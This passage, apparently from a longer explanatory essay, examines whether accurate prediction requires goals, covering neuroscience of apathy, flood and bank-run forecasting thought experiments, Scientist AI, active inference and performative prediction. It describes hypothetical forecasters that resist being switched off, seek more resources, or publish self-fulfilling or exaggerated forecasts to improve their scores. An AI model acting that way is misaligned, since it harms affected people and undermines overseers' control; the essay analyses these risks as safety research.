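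This evidence comes from clinical observation, so researchers had no control over where the damage fell. Many patients have trouble planning and organising their behaviour as well as starting it. *Disrupted Auto-Activation, Dysexecutive and Confabulating Syndrome* (De Witte, Engelborghs and colleagues, 2008) describes a stroke patient who had these problems and also produced false memories. Such a patient may do little partly because thinking has become difficult. The useful cases are patients who start almost nothing despite showing no cognitive impairment.

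Even a normal score on an intelligence test needs careful interpretation here, because the test provides the kind of outside stimulation that lifts the condition. An examiner sets a problem, waits for the answer and sets another. A good score shows that the patient can pursue a task goal when somebody else supplies it, but it doesn't show how much the patient works out about the world when alone.

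Researchers also disagree about what these patients have lost. *Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy* describes a room that researchers stocked with each visitor's favourite food, drinks, magazines and music. Patients with a form of dementia that affects the front of the brain still explored it very little. Perhaps they no longer valued the things in the room, or still valued them but couldn't act on that. A severe form of the second problem is called auto-activation deficit.

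*Cognitive, Emotional, and Auto-Activation Dimensions of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease* summarises an account by Levy and Dubois that fits this description. In their account, the damaged basal ganglia fail to amplify the signal that helps the front of the brain select a thought or action. The patient still responds emotionally to a situation, but the link between a reward and the behaviour that would obtain it is weak. *The Possible Role of Apathy on Conflict Monitoring* instead describes patients as usually having flat emotions and taking little pleasure in anything. If that is right, the damage also affects how they evaluate outcomes.

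Some people with a similar lack of drive clearly still have preferences. According to *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury*, they often know what they want to do and talk about their plans, but can't get started. They resemble a flood program that can rank every outcome but isn't connected to the gate motors. They show that a person can rank outcomes without acting on the ranking, but not that a person can foresee outcomes without ranking them. The patients with flat emotions and intact intellect would be better evidence for that, if their indifference is as deep as it looks.

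### From damaged learners to healthy ones

Without dopamine, a mouse that has learned where food is does not go and get it. A patient who can explain the benefits of eating lunch may still not get up and eat it. Knowing the consequences of an action is evidently not enough in these brains, and something else has to turn that knowledge into action.

These findings don't show that learners normally lack motives. An injury can also destroy a person's sight and spare their hearing, but that doesn't mean people are usually born with only one of the two. Healthy rats, mice and humans all want things, presumably because natural selection works against animals that know where food is but don't go to it. No known species resembles the philosopher Galen Strawson's imagined Weather Watchers, who have thoughts and feelings but no disposition to act. Someone who expects every capable learner to have wants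 could accept all of these findings and attribute the exceptions to genetic engineering and strokes.

However, rats, mice and humans are not three independent pieces of evidence, because all three are mammals that inherited their basal ganglia and dopamine systems from common ancestors. Motivation may accompany learning in all of them more because of that ancestry than because of how learning works in general.

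The experiments give a better reason to expect prediction and drive to go together. Tolman and Honzik's rats learned the maze by walking through it, and Robinson and colleagues had to rouse their mice with caffeine before the mice could learn. An animal that doesn't move sees little of a maze, so a learner that has to collect its own information may need some drive to build a good world model, even if it could keep the model after losing the drive. V-JEPA 2's predictor needed no drive because people had already moved the robot arm and recorded what happened.

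## Whether accurate prediction needs aims of its own

The flood program learned from records that people had already collected. A forecaster that had to go beyond existing records would need new measurements, and someone or something would have to decide which ones to take. Yudkowsky and Soares base their case against pure predictors on this point. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they argue that good prediction takes work. Predicting a physical system may require a new theory, and the theory may require an experiment. While building the apparatus, the experimenter may discover that it needs stronger magnets and have to change the plan. They count all of this as steering, along with deciding which thoughts to think and in what order, which even someone who only sits and thinks has to do.

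Another page of the supplement, *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, applies the argument to language models. It argues that a model that can predict a physics professor's answer to a student's new question online must be able to do the physics. Yudkowsky and Soares think that training a model purely to predict such text would probably lead it to steer eventually, starting with its own attention. They also expect it to develop pursuits besides prediction. They call the point moot because developers now also train models to complete tasks.

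This argument might show that a good predictor has to control its own computation, has to choose its observations, or will have goals about the wider world. Only goals about the wider world would make it dangerous in the way Yudkowsky and Soares fear, so it matters whether controlling its computation or choosing its observations would lead it to develop such goals.

### Choosing what to compute

Suppose the engineer needs a forecast by six o'clock and the program has time for one more simulation, either of the snow in the hills or of the tide at the river mouth. If the snow has barely changed all week, simulating the tide is more likely to improve the forecast. A routine that makes this choice has an evaluation, the expected gain in accuracy, and a planner that compares the options. It steers, because it reaches a good forecast whether the snow or the tide is harder to predict that day.

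But the program steers only its own calculations. Its options are simulations, none of which moves a gate, and its goal serves no further purpose once it has delivered the forecast. For it to have goals about the world, its options would have to include actions outside the program, such as renting more computers. Training could also leave a system with aims that nobody intended, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, but the task of choosing a simulation doesn't require such aims.

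### Choosing what to observe

Gathering observations involves the world more directly. The water authority might ask the program to pick one of ten sites for a new river gauge. The program ranks the sites by how much a reading from each would reduce the uncertainty in its forecasts, and a crew installs the gauge at the top-ranked site. Picking a site is still a task goal, and the program has only ten options.

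Now suppose the authority lets the program take any action it can find and scores it on the accuracy of all its forecasts over the next ten years. The program would score higher if it got more gauges or a bigger budget, or if it stopped the engineer from switching off the gauges to save money. These are instrumental goals about the wider world, and nobody wrote them into the program. They arise because the evaluation now covers long-run accuracy instead of the answer to one question, and because the program can now choose actions that nobody listed in advance.

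How the authority measures success also matters. If the program controls the gate and picks whichever setting gives its own forecasts the best logarithmic score, it will favor settings that make the river more predictable. An honest forecast averages −0.50 with the gate closed and −0.10 with it open, which makes a flood less likely. A third setting that was certain to flood the town would score 0, the best possible score, so the program would choose it.

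The authority could reward the program for learning instead. The program would then earn no reward for a flood it already expected, but it might try an unfamiliar gate setting on a wet night to see what happened. Nobody gave either program a preference about the town, but once a program controls the river, evaluating its forecasts also means evaluating what the river does.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not distinguish these two cases. They write that the best way to predict things is often to steer the world so that it fulfils the predictions, and give a scientist's experiment as an example. But a scientist normally runs an experiment to find out which prediction is true, and making a favourite prediction come true would be cheating.

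### What the records leave open

A forecaster may need experiments because a record of what happened doesn't always reveal what an action would do. Imagine a second dam whose records list only the gate setting and whether the town flooded. The gate was closed on 500 nights, with 100 floods, and open on another 500, with 10 floods. There are at least two possible explanations:

- **The gate causes floods.** Closing it backs water up into the town.
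- **Storms cause floods.** The gate has no effect on the town, but the keeper closed it whenever a storm was coming. Half the nights were stormy, and the town flooded on 20% of stormy nights and 2% of calm ones.

Both explanations fit the records perfectly. Under either one, a program gets the best possible score by forecasting a 20% risk on nights when the keeper closes the gate and a 2% risk on other nights. More records of the same kind, however many, wouldn't help it choose between them.

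The explanations disagree about what would happen if the mayor ordered the keeper to close the gate whatever the weather. Researchers who study causation write this as do(closed), to distinguish it from merely seeing that the gate is closed. If storms cause the floods, the order makes no difference to the town, and the risk is the average over stormy and calm nights:

P(flood | do(closed)) = 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.11

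| Flood risk | If the gate causes floods | If storms cause floods |
|---|---|---|
| Keeper closes the gate as usual | 20% | 20% |
| Keeper opens the gate as usual | 2% | 2% |
| Mayor orders it closed | 20% | 11% |
| Mayor orders it open | 2% | 11% |

Somebody has to set the gate without regard to the weather to settle the question from these two variables, but it doesn't have to be the program. An inspector might have set the gate by tossing a coin each night for 200 nights, and recorded 19 floods on the 100 closed nights and 3 on the 100 open ones. The expected counts are about 20 and 2 if the gate causes floods, and about 11 and 11 if storms do. The inspector's results are roughly a thousand times more likely under the first explanation. A program that reads the inspector's log can therefore learn what closing the gate does without operating it.

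The program does need a record that a coin decided the setting. If a clerk had copied those nights into the main records without a note, the program would have had no basis for treating them differently from the rest.

This works only for experiments that somebody has already run. Without the inspector's log, a program that found the two explanations equally likely should give a 15.5% risk for an ordered closure, halfway between 20% and 11%. That forecast reflects the program's uncertainty but doesn't help the mayor much. Yudkowsky and Soares are most interested in questions like this, whose answers nobody has recorded yet.

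Learning from other people's experiments can also be inefficient. Say a flood wall starts to leak at one of 1,000 possible water levels. An engineer who chooses each test after seeing the last result can halve the range every time and find the level in ten tests. Someone reading the results of tests at random levels would need about 2,000 of them to narrow the range as far. A passive predictor can still learn about causes, but a system that chooses its own experiments may learn far more from the same number of tests.

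### Moving the inquiry outside the predictor

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop the Scientist AI proposal in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. In an appendix, they respond to the objection that competitive AI systems have to run experiments, ask targeted questions and use tools, which seems to make them agents. They answer by separating the part that acts from the part that has to stay honest. People, or explicit code that people can inspect, determine what to investigate, and the predictor only supplies probabilities.

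For the flood wall, the outside code could be a short loop. It would get the probability of a leak at each level from the predictor, choose the level where a test would rule out the most possibilities, send a crew to test it, and give the result to the predictor. It would repeat these steps until it found the leak. This loop has the benefit of choosing its own tests, and anyone can read its goal in the code.

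Under the conditions Bengio and colleagues set on this arrangement, the outside code may use a tool only if that reduces the error on the current question. The predictor can receive the result as information, but the result must not be used to train it to influence the world through its requests. New documents first go through a step that marks each statement as a direct observation or as someone's claim. If a learned component chooses which tools to use, its designers should define success as better prediction, not as an effect on the world.

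The predictor's training is consequence-invariant, meaning that it does not reward the predictor for the effects of its answers. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder to carry out a plan across many of them.

Bengio and colleagues leave the predictor in control of its own computation. Their design includes a learned component called the Explainer, which proposes intermediate statements such as the outline of a proof. The predictor estimates how likely each statement is to be true and uses the results in its answer. So they agree with Yudkowsky and Soares that something has to choose which thoughts to think, but they dispute that this has to lead to goals about the world.

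The outside code also uses the predictor to estimate how likely a proposed action is to cause harm, and blocks the action if the risk is too far above the risk of doing nothing. This could prevent useful experiments. At the second dam, when both explanations are equally likely, the predicted flood risk is 15.5% for ordering the gate closed and 6.5% for ordering it open. A cautious limit might rule out the coin-toss experiment that would reveal whether closing the gate is dangerous. Human scientists face the same problem, and moving the decision into readable code doesn't remove it.

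One objection is that the predictor and the code together are an agent. The combined system chooses actions for their expected results, learns from what happens and tries again. Bengio and colleagues accept that people could use their predictor inside an agent, but leave the design of such an agent for other work. A badly written loop could flood the town even if the predictor inside it were perfectly honest. Their reply therefore leaves open whether inquiry can do without goals, but it shows that the goals can be outside the predictor. That is enough to answer the claim that a system must acquire goals of its own to forecast well.

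Keeping the predictor separate from the part that chooses what to investigate may reduce performance. Simple code can choose tests for a flood wall, but choosing what to investigate in medicine or physics takes judgement. A developer might get better results by training the whole system, predictor included, on how well its investigations turn out. Bengio and colleagues say this would bring back the pressure towards goals that they designed the system to avoid. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't estimate how much performance a developer would give up by keeping the parts separate. If the loss is large, competition may lead developers to build predictors with goals even though accurate prediction doesn't require them.

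### Desires as predictions

So far, the predictor's forecasts have been separate from the system's aims, but some neuroscientists and philosophers think that a desire is itself a kind of prediction. According to predictive processing, the brain constantly predicts the signals from its senses and tries to reduce any mismatch, either by changing the prediction or by acting to change the signals. To raise an arm, for instance, the brain predicts the sensations of a raised arm, and reflexes move the arm until those sensations arrive. This combined account of perception and action is called active inference.

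The theory faces an objection called the dark room problem. A creature in a dark, silent room that predicts darkness and silence is always right, so if all it does is reduce prediction errors, it would have no reason to leave. The flood program that preferred a guaranteed flood had the same problem. *What do predictive coders want?* (Klein, 2018) traces the idea to a 1992 remark by David Mumford, who compared perfect prediction to nirvana but didn't intend it as an objection.

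The problem also comes up in software. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) describes an artificial agent that can prefer events its world model already predicts with confidence. That preference would keep it where everything was predictable, so its designers adjust a parameter to make it favour actions that should improve its model.

One answer to the dark room problem is that living things have optimistic predictions that they don't give up. A creature in the dark room predicts a full stomach. As it gets hungrier, the prediction becomes more wrong, and the creature can correct the error only by going out to eat. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, describe a 2009 simulation by Karl Friston and colleagues that worked this way. The researchers chose the right sequence of events and showed it to the agent without letting it act. The agent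 learned to expect that sequence and reproduced it once they let it act.

These predictions also have to hold firm in some situations and change in others. A thirsty person who predicts that she will drink water should keep that prediction through a few dry hours, but drop it at once if she learns that the water is contaminated. As Junker and colleagues explain, it would be hard to get both from ordinary learning from evidence, because a long thirst is evidence that she won't drink. The brain would need a huge number of exceptions to cover every case.

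### Where the preferences enter

A newer version of active inference lets an agent compare plans by their *expected free energy*. The agent is most likely to choose the plan with the lowest value. *Learning Perception and Planning with Deep Active Inference* (2020) divides this quantity into two parts. One is the difference between what the agent predicts and what it prefers, usually called risk. The other is ambiguity, which measures how uncertain the agent's observations would be even if it knew the true state of the world. In symbols:

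G(plan) = Σ Q(o | plan) × ln[ Q(o | plan) / P(o; C) ] + ambiguity

Here o is an observation, Q is the probability the agent predicts for it under the plan, and P(o; C) is the probability the agent's preferences assign to it. C stands for the numbers that encode those preferences.

The first dam, with its flood risk of 2% when the gate is open and 20% when it is closed, shows what C does. If the gauge always shows clearly whether the town has flooded, ambiguity is zero for both plans and only the risk term matters:

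| Preferences in C | Risk term with gate open | Risk term with gate closed | Preferred setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% dry, 1% flood | 0.004 | 0.43 | Open |
| 1% dry, 99% flood | 4.42 | 3.19 | Closed |
| Same as the forecast | 0 | 0 | Neither |

The forecasts are the same in every row. In the last row, the agent has no preferences beyond its predictions, and the formula gives it no reason to choose one setting over the other. *Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference* (2022) describes this case as "liking whatever we predict will happen." If the gauge were less reliable, the agent might still choose a plan to reduce its uncertainty, but it wouldn't care whether the town stayed dry.

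*Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) points out that researchers write an agent's preferences with the letter P, as if they were part of its model of the world. This notation makes it easy to miss that the preferences usually differ from what the model predicts and stay fixed while the program runs. The paper also notes that researchers haven't clearly settled on one basic definition of expected free energy from which the others follow.

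Working systems need a source for their preferences. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) lists several, including reward functions borrowed from reinforcement learning, expert demonstrations and the agent's own past experience.

Learning preferences from experience comes closest to getting goals out of prediction. Junker and colleagues discuss simulations by Sajid and colleagues (2021) in which an agent with no preset preferences comes to prefer whatever it observes most often. If it meets obstacles more often than its intended destination, it learns to seek out obstacles. Junker and colleagues compare this to a visitor to an Italian village who orders at random, gets spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, and eats it for the rest of her life. Nobody chose the agent's preferences for it, but it develops them because the researchers gave it a place to store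 preferences and a rule that turns frequent events into preferred ones, both of which a program that only forecasts lacks.

### Explained or put in by hand?

Clark (2020), in *Beyond desire?*, argues that predictive processing can explain desire without any addition to the theory. On this view, a desire is a web of background expectations that shapes a person's predictions, some of which bring about action, and a single kind of mental state serves as both belief and desire. According to Junker and colleagues' summary, Clark thinks that people predict being in the state they want, and that the brain's confidence in this prediction determines how strongly it motivates them.

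Klein (2018) thinks the dark room problem is much more serious. He calls the proposed solutions "either empirically inadequate or computationally intractable". He allows that a general principle that living things minimise free energy might avoid the problem, but only as an idealised model that isn't literally true of real organisms. In *Predictive Processing*, an unpublished letter, Klein (2020) adds that correcting errors can be slow. A parent who offers a toddler one snack after another and hears only "no" may take a long time to find the right one, and an animal facing a lion doesn't have that long. So even if a prediction could in principle play the role of a desire, brains may not work that way.

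The newer formula seems to support Klein. Junker and colleagues point out that the standard programs keep beliefs about the world in two tables, called A and B, and preferences in a third, called C. An agent that prefers red can explore a world that is entirely blue, learn that it will only ever see blue, and still prefer red. Its preferences behave like desires, even if researchers call them something else. Junker and colleagues conclude that supporters of the theory must either keep a single kind of mental state and leave parts of human action unexplained, or explain more by reintroducing something like desire.

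Clark's supporters could also reply that the brain gives some predictions priority over others, an idea discussed in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* (Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld, 2024). This could explain why a hungry animal changes its surroundings instead of its expectations. But something has to determine which predictions get priority. In animals, evolution presumably does this, and in Friston's simulation the researchers did.

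Even if Clark is right, it wouldn't follow that accurate forecasters have desires. A hungry creature leaves the dark room because of predictions that it keeps even when the evidence is against them. Training a flood program for accuracy discourages such predictions, because a program that kept predicting the town would stay dry would lose points every time the town flooded. Such a prediction could survive this training only if the program could make it come true.

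## Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast about people can help cause the outcome it predicts, whereas publishing a flood forecast doesn't change how much rain falls. If a newspaper predicts that a bank is about to fail, its readers may withdraw their savings, and the bank may fail because they did. A system that only outputs probabilities can therefore influence events, and scoring it on accuracy may reward it for doing so.

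### A bank run

In a bank run, so many depositors ask for their money at once that the bank can't pay them all. Suppose that every morning a newspaper prints a program's forecast of the chance of a run. If the forecast is below 50%, most readers ignore it, and the true chance of a run is 10%. If it is 50% or higher, readers hurry to the bank, and the true chance is 98%.

The table gives the program's expected loss for several forecasts. The loss is the average logarithmic score without its minus sign, so lower is better.

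| Published forecast | True chance of a run | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 0.409 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.325 |
| 30% | 10% | 0.441 |
| 60% | 98% | 0.519 |
| 98% | 98% | 0.098 |

The forecasts of 10% and 98% are both accurate once the newspaper has printed them, but 98% has the lower expected loss because it is further from 50%. The flood program favored a guaranteed flood for the same reason once it controlled the gate. A program that picks the forecast with the lowest expected loss therefore announces 98% and causes the run. The forecast is honest, and the bank's failure benefits the program only by making the outcome easier to predict.

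Such a program wouldn't always choose the forecast that makes a run more likely. If panic raised the chance of a run to only 80%, an accurate forecast of 80% would have an expected loss of 0.50, and the program would announce 10% instead.

### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of later research, claims that all model predictions about people are performative. That seems too broad, since a forecast that nobody reads or acts on changes nothing. People sometimes make a prediction in order to change the outcome, as when a doctor predicts that a patient will develop a disease so that it can be prevented.

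Let f(p) be the true probability of an event after someone publishes the forecast p. A forecast is a *fixed point* if f(p) = p, meaning that it is still accurate after people have reacted to it. At least one fixed point exists if f is continuous, but there may be none if people's reactions jump at some value of p.

Perdomo and colleagues' framework also covers models that make many predictions. Such a model has a set of adjustable numbers, θ, and D(θ) is the data that the world produces once people use the model. The framework has two standards for a good model:

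- **Performatively stable:** θ* minimises Loss(θ, D(θ*)). The model is the best one for the data that its own use produces.
- **Performatively optimal:** θ* minimises Loss(θ, D(θ)). The model has the lowest loss even after allowing for the different data that other models would have produced.

For the bank, 10% and 98% are both stable, but only 98% is optimal.

Stability guarantees little about a model's quality. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) compares stable models to echo chambers, because the data they produce never contradict them. If a newspaper always announced a 98% chance of a bank run, and runs followed 98% of the time, its record would be excellent, but it wouldn't show that the banks could have survived. A stable model can also score badly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases in which the stable model is arbitrarily far from the optimal one, and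 others in which methods that search for stability arrive at the model with the highest loss.

### Predict-O-Matic

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, wrote a short story about this problem, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019). In it, a company is building a machine to predict everything from the weather to politics. An intern points out that people will act on the machine's answers, so there could be several answers that would each come true if the machine gave it. The machine will therefore need a way to choose among them. The intern wants it to choose the answer that leads to the best future. The founder is horrified by the idea of a machine that steers the world by somebody's values, and decides that it will give the answer with the lowest expected error.

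The founder thinks this rule is neutral. The intern first imagines it producing calm markets and moderate politicians, but then realises that a ruined company or a dictatorship might be easier to predict than a healthy company or a free country. The story shows that when more than one forecast would come true if published, honesty doesn't determine which to publish, and a forecaster that minimises error will choose the one that leads to the most predictable future.

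The founder also assumes that the machine will follow this rule because the company wants accurate predictions. Demski wrote the story while thinking about what he called partial agency, in which a system optimises in some ways but ignores others that would also improve its score. A machine could learn to adjust its forecasts to fit events without ever learning to influence the events themselves.

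### Why the best score can require a false forecast

In the bank example, the best-scoring forecast was at least honest, because the depositors reacted only to whether the forecast reached 50%. Exaggerating from 98% to 99% would therefore have changed nobody's behaviour. Real readers would probably react more gradually.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example of a bank whose depositors do:

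f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%, but none of them has the best score under the logarithmic rule. The best-scoring forecast is about 97%, and the true chance of a run after the newspaper prints it is about 94%. The expected loss is 0.25 for that forecast, compared with 0.33 for an honest forecast of 90%.

If the program exaggerates slightly and forecasts 91% instead of 90%, the true chance rises to about 90.6%. The run is now slightly more predictable, which lowers the expected loss by about 0.014, while the error in the forecast adds less than 0.0001. For small exaggerations, the benefit grows in proportion to the exaggeration and the penalty grows with its square, so exaggerating slightly lowers the loss overall.

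Oesterheld and colleagues proved that the problem affects every strictly proper scoring rule, not just the logarithmic one. A rule is strictly proper if only an honest forecast gets the best expected score when forecasts don't influence the outcome. Under mild assumptions about how the world reacts to forecasts, the forecast with the best score is almost never a fixed point, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero.

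They also simulated 948 random worlds, each with five possible outcomes, and scored forecasts with a rule based on squared error. On average, the best-scoring forecast was 0.10 away from the true probabilities, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers. This suggests that the errors need not be tiny, but it doesn't estimate how wrong a real forecaster would be, because the worlds were toy examples with simple linear reactions.

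A different scoring rule can help if there are only two outcomes, such as run or no run. Oesterheld and colleagues showed how to design a rule that keeps the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as one likes, provided that people's reactions to the forecast have a known maximum strength. But the rule has to penalize errors at some probabilities exponentially more than errors at others. They compare it to paying a human forecaster millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. An AI trained under such a rule might forecast badly at probabilities where the penalties are small.

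With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every possible reaction of a given strength. Even with two outcomes, a rule that made the program almost perfectly honest would still score some fixed points higher than others. Because of the mathematical form of these rules, the best-scoring fixed point is always the one with the highest or lowest probability.

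### When the pressure exists

These results describe the forecast that would get the best score. Whether a system gives that forecast depends on how it learned and how it picks its answers.

Suppose the newspaper trains its program on a century of bank failures and then stops training it. Every bank in the records had survived or failed before the program existed. No forecast could score better by changing what happened, so training creates no pressure to influence events. The program can still learn that forecasts influence people if the records include newspapers whose predictions started bank runs.

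The program may also cause a run without any such pressure. For example, it might start with a forecast of a 60% risk for a new bank. If it considers how readers will react before the newspaper prints the forecast, it might revise 60% to 98% and then stop, because 98% would still be accurate after publication. If it had started at 20%, the same process would have led it to 10%. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a system trained on historical data could behave like this. It would search for a forecast that matches the risk it predicts once that forecast is published, and the result would depend on its starting forecast.

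Now suppose the newspaper keeps training the program on what happens after each forecast. The usual method, gradient descent, makes many small adjustments that each reduce the loss. After a bank run, it slightly raises the program's forecasts for similar banks, and after a quiet day it lowers them. It calculates each adjustment as if the outcome would have been the same whatever the program had forecast.

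At Oesterheld and colleagues' bank, these updates would tend to move a program that starts at 55% down to 10%, and one that starts at 65% up to 90%. The second program wouldn't go on to 97%, because at 90% its forecast already matches how often runs happen. The updates push the program towards accuracy, but not towards the more predictable outcome. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves a similar result for a broad class of methods that learn as data arrive. Such a method will converge to stability if its average loss per round approaches that of the best single model on the same data.

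Other ways of updating do create the pressure. The newspaper might try a hundred versions of the program at a hundred similar banks and keep those with the lowest losses. At banks where readers react at 50%, versions that announced 98% would average a loss of 0.098, and versions that announced 10% would average 0.325. The newspaper would therefore keep the versions that caused runs, even if it wanted only accuracy. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that a search over training settings could have the same effect if it judged each setting by the total score it produced. Reinforcement learning could also have this effect if it treated each forecast as an action and its score as a reward.

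The difference is whether each training update follows the slope of the score with the outcome held fixed, or the slope of the expected score, which includes the forecast's effect on the outcome. A developer could therefore create or remove the pressure by changing the training method, without changing the data or the scoring rule.

**A system that reasons about its score.** A program could also work out how readers would react to every possible forecast and publish the one with the lowest expected loss. This is the founder's rule in Demski's story. The pressure now applies to every forecast, even if nobody updates the program afterwards. The program has an evaluation, its expected loss, and a planner that searches for the best forecast to publish. It steers the bank towards or away from a run, although nobody gave it a goal about banks.

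LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, an introduction to the design by Bengio and colleagues, illustrates the incentive with a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to predict the World Cup accurately. The player could predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly. The bank program can only issue a forecast, but that forecast can also cause the outcome it predicts.

Training on old records neither rewards nor penalises this kind of reasoning. When forecasts can't affect events, the honest forecast has the lowest expected loss, so a program that reports its beliefs and one that minimises its loss would give identical answers about every bank in the archive. They would differ only after the newspaper started printing their forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that a model may pursue a different objective in new situations, even if its training gave it the right incentives.

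### Forecasts that nobody reads

One remedy is to ask for a forecast of a world that the forecast can't affect. Stuart Armstrong proposed doing this with a "counterfactual oracle", where an oracle is an AI that only answers questions. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) describes the idea.

The newspaper could set one up as follows. Each morning, after the program makes its forecast, a random device seals it with a probability of one in a hundred. Nobody reads a sealed forecast until the newspaper scores it against what happened. The newspaper prints the other forecasts but doesn't score them. The program can improve its score only by being right on days when nobody sees its forecast, so it gains nothing by causing a run.

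This removes the incentive, but the program now forecasts what would happen if its forecast were not published, and readers care about what will happen once it is. Suppose rumours have spread, and without a published forecast the chance of a run is 60%. The program correctly forecasts 60%. If the newspaper prints that number, readers panic and the chance rises to 98%, even though the program had no incentive to cause a run.

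The method also wastes data. To collect 100 scored forecasts, the newspaper needs about 10,000 mornings or 10,000 separate banks. The sealed days also have to be ordinary in every other way. If readers expect a forecast and find a blank space, the blank may alarm them too. Counterfactual oracles are better suited to questions whose answers people can use without changing the event, such as when a comet will return, but those questions pose little danger even without the method.

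### Publishing as an intervention

Bengio and colleagues let the predictor take the effect of publication into account, but don't let it choose what to publish. They treat a published forecast as an intervention, like the mayor's order to close the gate. The predictor answers questions of the form "What is the chance of a run if the newspaper publishes 10%?" Separate code then looks for a forecast q that satisfies

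q = P(run | do(publish q))

For the bank where readers react at 50%, the code finds two forecasts, 10% and 98%. An explicit rule that people have checked then selects one, for example the one with the lower predicted chance of harm. The newspaper prints 10%. Even on the day of the rumours, this forecast is accurate and calms the depositors, whereas printing the counterfactual oracle's 60% would start a run.

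The predictor's training is consequence-invariant, so it gets no reward from whichever forecast the code selects. If the newspaper later records what happened, Bengio and colleagues would allow the result to be used as an ordinary observation in a new round of training. If the record includes the published forecast, the next predictor could learn from it how readers react, just as the inspector's note about the coin revealed what the gate did.

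The predictor has to model those reactions accurately. If readers actually panic at 8%, a forecast of 10% starts a bank run. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. It is uncertain whether what the predictor learns from them would apply to frightened savers.

Sometimes no fixed point exists. Suppose a regulator guarantees all deposits whenever the forecast reaches 50%. The chance of a run is 70% if the forecast is below 50% and 5% otherwise, so no forecast is accurate once published. Bengio and colleagues say the code could then choose the forecast that comes closest to being accurate. If the newspaper prints whole percentages, that forecast is 49%, which is wrong by 21 points and leaves the bank with a 70% chance of a run. A forecast of 50% would be wrong by 45 points but would reduce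 the chance of a run to 5%.

When there are several fixed points, somebody has to decide which one the code should select. The choice is easy when the forecast is about a bank run, which almost everyone wants to avoid. It is harder in an election where forecasting a win for either candidate would persuade enough wavering voters to make the forecast true. A rule against causing harm doesn't settle which forecast to issue unless someone decides which candidate would do more harm. Choosing at random would be impartial, but the random choice would then decide the election.

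The code can also publish nothing, just as it can block a risky experiment. But on the day of the rumours, publishing nothing leaves a 60% chance of a run. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding a forecast is the cautious option and say that cases where it isn't need separate analysis.

Oesterheld and colleagues mention the more modest approach of using such a system only for questions with a single, desirable fixed point. That would avoid choosing between fixed points, but it would rule out many questions about markets and elections. For those questions, a person has to choose which forecast to announce or write the rule for choosing it.

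## Predicting agents and being one

The flood program can forecast a river without modelling anyone's plans, because a river has no plans. Language models predict text, which people usually write for a purpose, such as selling a car or getting a landlord to fix the boiler. If a model accurately continues a letter asking a landlord for a repair, the text it produces will also press for the repair. A model can therefore produce goal-directed text even if its training rewarded only prediction.

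Developers first train a language model on a huge collection of documents to predict each token, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. Researchers call the result a *base model*. Given any text, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. To generate text, a separate program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

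### How a base model continues a plan

Suppose a user gives a base model the opening of a thriller in which Mara wants to flood the town. She has stolen a key to the dam's control room and knows that the guard goes home at midnight. The text breaks off after "She decided to wait until".

A model that connects these facts might give "midnight" a probability of 60%, while one that relied only on which words tend to follow "wait until" might give it 5%. If the author did write "midnight", the first forecast gets a logarithmic score of −0.51 and the second gets −3.00. Over many such passages, training favours models that keep track of what characters want and know.

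If the user lets the model continue the story, Mara will probably go to the dam at midnight. If the guard comes back for his coat, she will probably hide. She adapts to obstacles to reach an outcome, but the model also writes the obstacles. In a children's story, the model would probably write that she gets caught, because villains in children's stories usually do. If the opening had followed the engineer who notices the missing key, the model would have written plans for Mara's arrest.

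In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah describe a story completed by the base model behind Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the story, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, but David secretly wants the job himself and gives her a lukewarm reference. Marks and colleagues argue that completing the story requires modeling what both characters believe and want, and what the story's implied author intends.

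The goals in such text can have real effects. If someone connected the thriller to the gate motors so that Mara's commands operated them, the town would flood, whether or not the network had goals of its own.

### The simulator and its characters

The pseudonymous writer janus argued in 2022 that goals like Mara's belong to the character and not to the network. Janus called the network a simulator and compared it to the laws of physics, which govern how a woman walks to a dam and how a rock rolls down a hill without having her aims. Similarly, a base model will continue the saboteur's story or the engineer's, and if the next page is a weather report, it will continue that instead.

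Janus also adapted Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to predictors. A predictor can simulate agents with any goal and any level of skill, up to the limit of its own abilities. Better prediction doesn't necessarily make the simulated agents more competent, since an accurate simulation of a poor chess player has to play badly.

Janus argued against calling the network an agent whose only goal is to predict text well, because such an agent should try to make text more predictable, improve itself and avoid being switched off. Base models get no training that would encourage this behavior. They learn to predict documents that people have already written, just as the bank program learned from old records.

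The blog Astral Codex Ten illustrates the point with a text that depends on the contents of an old manuscript. A person who had to predict the text might phone a librarian at Oxford to ask. OpenAI's GPT models don't evaluate that option when they predict text, even if they could generate instructions for making the call.

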